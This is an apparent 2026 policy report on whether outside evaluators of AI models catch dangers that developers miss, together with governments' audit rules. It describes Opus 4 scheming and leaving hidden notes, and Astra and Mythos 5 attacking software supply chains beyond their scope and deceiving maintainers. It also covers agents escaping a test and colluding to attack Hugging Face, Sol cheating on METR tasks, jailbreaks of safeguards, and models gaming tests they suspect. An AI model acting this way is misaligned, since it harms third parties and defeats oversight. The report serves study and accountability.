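Outside testers have found dangerous behaviour that developers' own tests did not show, and have broken safeguards that developers relied on. Developers usually responded by repairing the safeguards. Examples of outside tests stopping or delaying a release are much harder to find.

### A warning about an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 saved before training was complete. When deception would help the model reach its goal, it schemed so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version to the public or its own staff. Among other things, the model tried to write self-spreading code and left hidden notes for later versions of itself.

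Anthropic published this advice when it released Opus 4 that May. The advice concerned only the snapshot, so Anthropic did not go against it by releasing a later version. Anthropic also wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in early versions. If so, Apollo confirmed a danger that Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic said it had mostly fixed the problem, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have done so as thoroughly without Apollo's warning.

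### Broken safeguards

Government tests of safeguards have had clearer effects. In July 2025, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product in which a model operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI responded to some of them by changing its systems and retraining its filters.

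Anthropic let both institutes test early versions of its filters, and one weakness they found led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard instead of patching it. In each of these cases, an outsider got past a defence that the developer meant to rely on, and the developer changed it. However, the accounts come from the companies and the institutes, and both have reason to present what AISI describes as a voluntary collaboration as a success.

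A broken safeguard doesn't by itself show that the developer was overconfident. By December 2025, every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Because every system failed, this result can't show which developers have better defences. The time testers need to break the safeguards is more informative, and it had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. These findings contradict any claim that nobody can break a developer's safeguards, but a developer may still be right that its safeguards will stop most amateurs.

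OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) draws a similar lesson from AISI's test of GPT-5.5. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to answer all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI concludes that testing a safeguard with simple prompts supports only claims about how it handles simple prompts. It adds that testers with an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look worse than it is. OpenAI does not say in the article what it changed in response to the jailbreak.

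### Two competitors test each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including some about weapons. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far less often but made more things up.

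OpenAI already had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in wide use, so it presumably considered them safe enough. Anthropic's results are evidence that the two models were weaker than some alternatives, but not that the complete products, with all their safeguards, were unsafe. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it said was better in several of the areas tested. Neither company withdrew a model because of the exchange, and GPT-5 was too far along in development for the results to explain much of its improvement.

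A competitor has the skill and computing power to run demanding tests, and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But it also has a reason to be lenient if it expects to be tested in return. And because the two companies train and test models in similar ways, they may miss the same faults.

### Was GPT-6 Astra safer than its predecessor?

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI had tested Astra before the release and found the opposite in one kind of situation.

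AISI tested whether the models would attack targets outside simulated hacking exercises. In these exercises, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The worst outcome was a supply-chain attack, in which a model tries to insert malicious code into software that other people use. Other AI models simulated the internet and every tool, so the attacks could not reach a real system. AISI also had the cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking, switched off.

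The table compares this test with others in the system card. The AISI figures are the final ones, from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted service during very hard hacking problems | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a monitor that had blocked an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
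| Looking for a way round a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing a supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The older GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in AISI's test, though AISI ran it on fewer scenarios.

The gap between Astra and Sol is probably not due to chance. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times. Even if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, leaving only 100 independent results per model, the gap would be more than four standard errors.

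The choice of scenarios could have counted against Astra, because AISI set aside the ten that had most often produced attacks by Astra in early testing. But if the 29.2% covers all 100 scenarios, Astra's rate on the other ninety would still be about 21% even if every run of those ten ended in a completed attack. Sol's rate on the same ninety could be at most 7%. AISI designed all the scenarios to draw out this behaviour, so none of these rates is an estimate for ordinary use.

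OpenAI and AISI may both have measured correctly. OpenAI's hardest test gave the model access to two planted services close to its assigned target, while AISI's gave it a simulated internet with many third parties. Because OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, Astra may have learned not to tamper with a test's infrastructure without learning to avoid interfering with third parties. OpenAI's own data hinted at a problem when it simulated 54,218 tasks from its staff's coding work. Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol (34 against 73), but more flags for searching for credentials.

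Astra also seems to have taken advantage of vague instructions. When AISI added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", out-of-scope actions in the ten worst scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the original version of those scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and treated this as approval in 44% of runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is an improvement, but it offers little protection if the model treats an automated reply as approval.

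AISI's main doubt about its result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the attacks but still find the behaviour concerning.

The same doubt applies to reassuring results. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and the model showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore told OpenAI that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

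OpenAI knew about AISI's early results before the release and included them in the system card, which gave a figure of 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI made its simulation more realistic after early testing, which may explain some of the later rise to 29.2%, although the two figures may not count exactly the same behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, criticises OpenAI for leaving these findings out of its launch announcement. People who read only the announcement saw OpenAI's confident view without the main evidence against it.

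There is no sign that the finding delayed Astra. OpenAI released it with filters and a system that monitors for misaligned actions, but says its internal use of Astra shaped those safeguards. On September 9th, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. The warning made OpenAI's claim more modest, but OpenAI did not say whether AISI's result was the reason for it, and still described Astra as better aligned than Sol.

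### Attacks on real people

AISI designed the Astra test after an accident in its own testing. In July 2026, it was using seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability. It had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the models access to the internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

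Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

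These counts do not establish failure rates of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol reused an access token left by another company's agent, so its single bad run depended partly on that agent's actions. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds.

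AISI discovered the attack by accident, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It had assumed that models with alignment training did not need to be told to leave strangers alone. OpenAI and Anthropic were finding similar behaviour in their own tests that month, so AISI's discovery was not the first warning to either company. However, AISI says that the deception of real people went further than it had anticipated.

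The documented changes were mostly to the testing. When AISI discovered the attack, it disabled internal access to the most capable models. It also introduced tighter controls on internet access and began building monitoring that can stop a run in progress. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope and safeguards of outside tests. Neither organisation mentions a change to the models themselves in its account.

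AISI's later investigation, carried out in close cooperation with Anthropic, is more useful for judging safety claims. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely believed that its targets were simulated. They returned the model to the point just before it submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary of earlier work from which it would continue, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They simulated everything that followed.

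After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with 16 edits it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared, including models from both companies, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm.

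A developer who tests a model's judgement by asking it questions could therefore become far too confident about what it will do during a long, difficult task. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not attack in this experiment. AISI thinks this may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment, which makes the result less reassuring.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that its target was simulated, such as the presence of a file that any programmer who uses AI tools might have. After an incident in its own testing, Anthropic had already concluded that its offline monitor would probably not have flagged the model, because such reasoning makes an attack look legitimate. Järviniemi and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, showed that the problem was more widespread when they found the same kind of reasoning in other models, though less often.

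### After the attack on Hugging Face

METR began its best-known investigation of an AI incident only after the harm had occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's internal hacking tests and broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

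This gave the public an outside account of how and why the agents had cooperated, which is valuable when the only other account comes from the company responsible. But OpenAI had made some of its largest changes before METR published. Earlier in August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and tests. METR may have influenced OpenAI privately, but the attack itself is enough to explain these changes.

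OpenAI has since built tests for unwanted contact between agents. In one, it gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board full of improper instructions. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI says this work draws on its own report about the incident.

Outsiders had already studied several parts of the problem. In March, AISI published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a test runs. In April, it reported that an agent inside a sandbox had identified AISI by name. On July 21st, about a week after the attack, it reported that models had cheated in all of its own cyber evaluations. None of AISI's summaries of this work mentions hundreds of agents organising themselves. Four days after the report on cheating, AISI's own agents began taking unsanctioned actions on the open internet,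 which AISI had not expected even though it knew that models cheat.

Limited access is part of the explanation. Testers told Axios that they sometimes got days instead of weeks with a new model. They often share a single connection with a cap on its use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Under those conditions, an outsider could hardly have run 1,200 agents at once. Apollo has also pointed out that tests just before a release come too late to catch an attack like this one.

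### A danger that surprised the outsiders more

Sometimes the developer recognises a danger first. OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules. Among other evidence, OpenAI reported that the model had combined several flaws to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. If the runs are independent, this implies a success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The original Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, while Sol failed every time.

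The network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways. It had no human defenders, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, the result supports OpenAI's rating of Astra and shows that AISI had underestimated how fast such models would improve. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the public one had stricter safeguards.

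Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports another outside test, is more cautious. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that Sol had not found, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. All three organisations agree that Astra was a large advance on Sol.

### The cases nobody publishes

These cases don't show how often outside tests find something new, because nobody publishes a full list of tests. Some tests that find nothing get a sentence or two. The Astra system card, for example, says that AISI found no instance of the model sabotaging AI safety research. In Apollo's test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test. Other tests that found nothing have probably gone unmentioned, which would make outside testing look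 more productive than it is.

The public record may also omit some of the evaluators' biggest successes. OpenAI reviews and approves what its paid testers publish, and its contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. If OpenAI abandoned a model because of a tester's findings, the model's outputs would stay confidential, and the tester would need OpenAI's permission to publish those findings. So the lack of public cases in which an outsider stopped a release is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

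"Missed" can mean several things in the published cases. Anthropic says it already knew about the scheming in the Opus 4 snapshot, so the finding was new only to the public. OpenAI had apparently not tested whether large groups of agents would cooperate in an attack. With Astra, OpenAI had tested for closely related behaviour, received a contrary result from AISI, and still judged that the model was better aligned. Only this last case clearly concerns overconfidence, and it remains unresolved because AISI can't say how much of the behaviour depended on the simulation.

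AISI could build the Astra test quickly because it already knew from Mythos 5 what to look for. It acknowledges that a full assessment would also have to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an urgent, unsolved problem. AISI found such a failure by accident in its July runs, because it had given the models more freedom than it now considers safe.

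## Do governments know more because of outside evaluators?

Governments know considerably more about what AI models can do because their own institutes test them. They know much less about what happens inside AI companies, because they still depend mostly on what developers choose to tell them. Legislators have begun to change this, but the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers won't require them until 2028.

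### How fast models are getting better at hacking

The British government's estimate of AI progress in hacking went out of date twice in about six months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures this progress by a model's time horizon, the length of hacking task it completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which did much better than either trend predicted. It does not yet know whether their results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

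The revision matters to anyone planning ahead because the length would grow eightfold in two years if it doubled every 8 months, but about 34-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

In AISI's tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculated each model's time horizon from the model's successes and failures, and the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. It then fitted an exponential curve to the best models' time horizons over time.

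The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving any one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's published results on software tasks. METR uses its own tasks, so its results are useful support for the estimate, but both organisations measure difficulty by how long tasks take people, so they could share some errors.

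The newest models are harder to measure because they can complete nearly every task in the test. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Both models were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI imposes the limit to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that it understates what models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. An official who took the published figures as the most these models could do would therefore underestimate them.

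Testing a model only once can also mislead a government. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which completed both of AISI's simulated company networks, including one that no model had completed before. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra later showed that AISI could underestimate progress even when tracking it this closely.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used its tests to estimate how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found the model was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

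| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (programming) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
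| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

DeepSeek and CAISI chose different benchmarks, so DeepSeek could look better in its own report without misreporting anything. CAISI reran GPQA Diamond and reproduced DeepSeek's score, which fits Epoch AI's finding that developers seldom inflate such scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 on most of the mathematics and science benchmarks. It falls well behind on PortBench, hacking and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek had included in its report. The PortBench tasks and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so a developer can't easily train a model on them.

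CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam research, to turn these scores into a number of months. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and puts the model's chance of solving the task at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on any given task Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek's odds of success and GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times. CAISI then compared the best Chinese models with the trend for American ones to get the lag of eight months.

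That figure depends on how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five subjects, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in the table. If the weights apply to these nine benchmarks, the three on which DeepSeek did worst make up half of the total weight. Weighting every benchmark equally would reduce their share to a third and probably shrink the gap. A single ability score also doesn't show that the model's weaknesses are concentrated in a few kinds of task.

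Outsiders can't fully check the result either. CAISI built PortBench itself and had not yet published a detailed description of it. It also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the problems. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the success of American companies.

There are good reasons not to dismiss CAISI's evaluation as industrial promotion. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI provides strong evidence that DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks made the model look better than it is, but weaker evidence that the lag was eight months rather than, say, five.

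CAISI could run this test without DeepSeek's help because anyone can download the model. To test unreleased American models, it needs the developers' cooperation. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order of June 2nd that told agencies to set up a scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access. The order rules out making participation compulsory. CAISI's own position is also insecure because Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

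### Whether findings change decisions

In Britain, the findings reach people in power. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an emailed statement that the government's testing showed hacking abilities advancing "much faster than we expected", according to a news article reposted on longform.social. Ministers rarely admit they underestimated something, so this is fairly good evidence that AISI changed what the government believed.

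Connecting a finding to a decision is harder. AISI says it tracks progress in hacking to help governments prepare, and that it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. It links to the Centre's advice on using AI to find weaknesses in software. But AISI doesn't say its estimates changed this advice, and it names no law, budget or order that followed from them.

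CAISI's report on DeepSeek doesn't name a decision either. How far China lags is relevant to whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 members of both parties in Congress pushed for tighter limits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes this push to a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and to anger over how the administration had policed chip sales, rather than to CAISI's estimate.

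Governments also learn from private evaluators. In one small, documented case, AISI used METR's data to check its own trend. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI, may be a more important example. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, was adding audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. METR had published its findings on Anthropic's use of AI in research the same month. Those findings may have influenced her, but Lau and colleagues do not make that connection, and the timing alone can't establish it.

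### An intrusion that Australia heard about late

Testing models doesn't tell a government when one of them causes an incident. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company told the Australian government on September 10th, between ten days and almost six weeks later.

Australia has its own AI safety institute, and in May it had agreed with AISI to share research findings and good practice in testing. Such an agreement does not help when only the developer knows about an incident. An evaluator inside the company might have learned of the intrusion sooner, but could have warned Australia only if its contract allowed it.

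The new American rules on reporting incidents might not have helped much either. Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but the state's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that got into a government website without causing such harm would probably fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act is more likely to cover such a case, because its sponsors' summary includes loss of control in the definition and doesn't mention injury. But under both schemes the developer reports to American officials, who would then have to decide whether to tell Australia.

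### What the rules require

| Rule | Status | Outside check | Who receives the findings | Must the evaluator see internal evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code linked to a binding law | Tests of models, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office | Yes, enough to do the tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | The public and state officials, with redactions | Yes, including unredacted documents |
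| California SB 813 | Law, but developers need not take part | Assessment by state-designated organisations | No duty to send findings about models to the state | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law | None required by the register of auditors itself | The register itself gives the state no findings | Registration alone gives no access |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge of September 29th, 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator | No legal duty to tell anyone | No legal right to see it |
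| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | The public and federal officials | Yes, including unredacted documents |

Illinois has gone furthest of the American states. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1st, 2028. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result.

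The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

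The auditor will see more than the government that requires the audit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer makes the redactions, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. Any unredacted reports that officials do hold are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. But if a developer refuses to hand one over, the law gives officials no obvious way to compel it.

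The audit checks only whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follows it, and meets the law's other transparency requirements. It doesn't check whether the plan is good enough, and the auditor doesn't have to test any models. A developer with a weak plan could therefore get a clean audit, which readers might mistake for evidence that its models are safe.

Another part of the law deals with overconfidence more directly by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely claims too much is therefore safe from penalties if its mistake was reasonable. But a developer would find it harder to call a claim reasonable if an auditor had already shown it to be unfounded.

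The European Union asks for tests of the models themselves. Developers can sign its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. In the code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the models that pose the most serious risks, and to give these evaluators adequate access, information and time. The developer uses the results in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

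The Code has two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The developer makes the initial judgement, so an overconfident developer could exempt itself from the check that might have corrected it. A developer is also excused if it searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. There are only a few dozen evaluators worldwide, so developers could easily come to rely on this exception.

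California has mostly set rules for evaluators. SB 813, signed on September 9th, 2026, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Designated organisations will report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes in their governance and funding, but not on what they found in any model. A developer may still have a reason to hire one, because courts can treat an audit that follows the state's standards as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

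AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Both laws could help governments indirectly by making it easier to identify competent evaluators. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar scheme would work there.

The pledge in the White House Accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator is not legally binding. A company could let its auditor see very little, or keep the results to itself, without breaking the law.

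### The federal bill

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by Rep. Trahan's office, would give the federal government much more information than Illinois will get. It copies much of the Illinois audit but would also give auditors access to staff and computer systems. Federal officials would receive a redacted copy of each audit report. A separate clause would require a developer that redacts a publication to give an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Read together, the two clauses would let at least one official see what the developer had removed.

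The bill would also require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether their precautions are adequate. The Illinois audit does not assess this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the organisation could see unredacted material at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. None of the other rules in the table connects an outside evaluator's finding so directly to a government's power to act.

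A government also needs people who can understand the information it receives. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the bill gives the Under Secretary many duties but makes little provision for the office that would carry them out. The office's duties would include writing rules, licensing verifiers and reviewing incident reports, and much of the preparation would be due within 180 days.

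Some legislators would rather have the government evaluate models. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. MeriTalk reports that his American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, includes testing by both government and independent experts.

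None of these federal proposals is law. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23rd, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill had gained 11 co-sponsors by mid-November.

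Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan began rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. The July version would stop states from imposing their own audit rules on frontier developers, and its sponsors name the Illinois law as a target. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If Congress passes neither version before the new members take their seats in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

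## How often are the evaluators themselves wrong?

Nobody has counted how often outside evaluators are wrong, but some of their known errors are large. METR's estimates for one model differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on one scoring decision. Epoch AI had to address errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. Both organisations disclosed these faults themselves, so an evaluator that never looks for its own mistakes will seem more reliable than one that finds and reports them.

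### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

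The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Not at all (it discards the attempts) | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | Over 270 | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards a skill that the test was not meant to measure. Discarding these attempts leaves METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of its estimate then rises to more than five years of full-time work.

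METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. The interval for its standard method, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates because it accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the outcomes of the attempts, but not from the choice of scoring rule. A reader who treated it as the full range of uncertainty would be overconfident.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was sensible after the measurement failed, but it makes METR's conclusion less independent of OpenAI's own testing.

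### Errors in the measurements

Even when a model doesn't cheat, its time horizon depends on a statistical model. METR has about 230 tasks and usually lets an AI model attempt each one eight times. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

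Until March 3rd, 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through its results falls to 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore overstated the time horizons of the best models, and fixing it cut recent estimates by up to 20%.

After the fix, METR (2026) looked for other weaknesses, mainly by reanalysing the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In one check, the researcher altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, because a few failures on easy tasks had been keeping the fitted curve flat.

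Other reasonable changes also lowered the estimates.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Fitting other kinds of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |

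The last adjustment matters because METR doesn't know exactly how long its tasks take people. It thinks 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In January, METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR believes, since a task is more likely to be in that group if METR has overestimated its length. With this adjustment, and using only private tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure.

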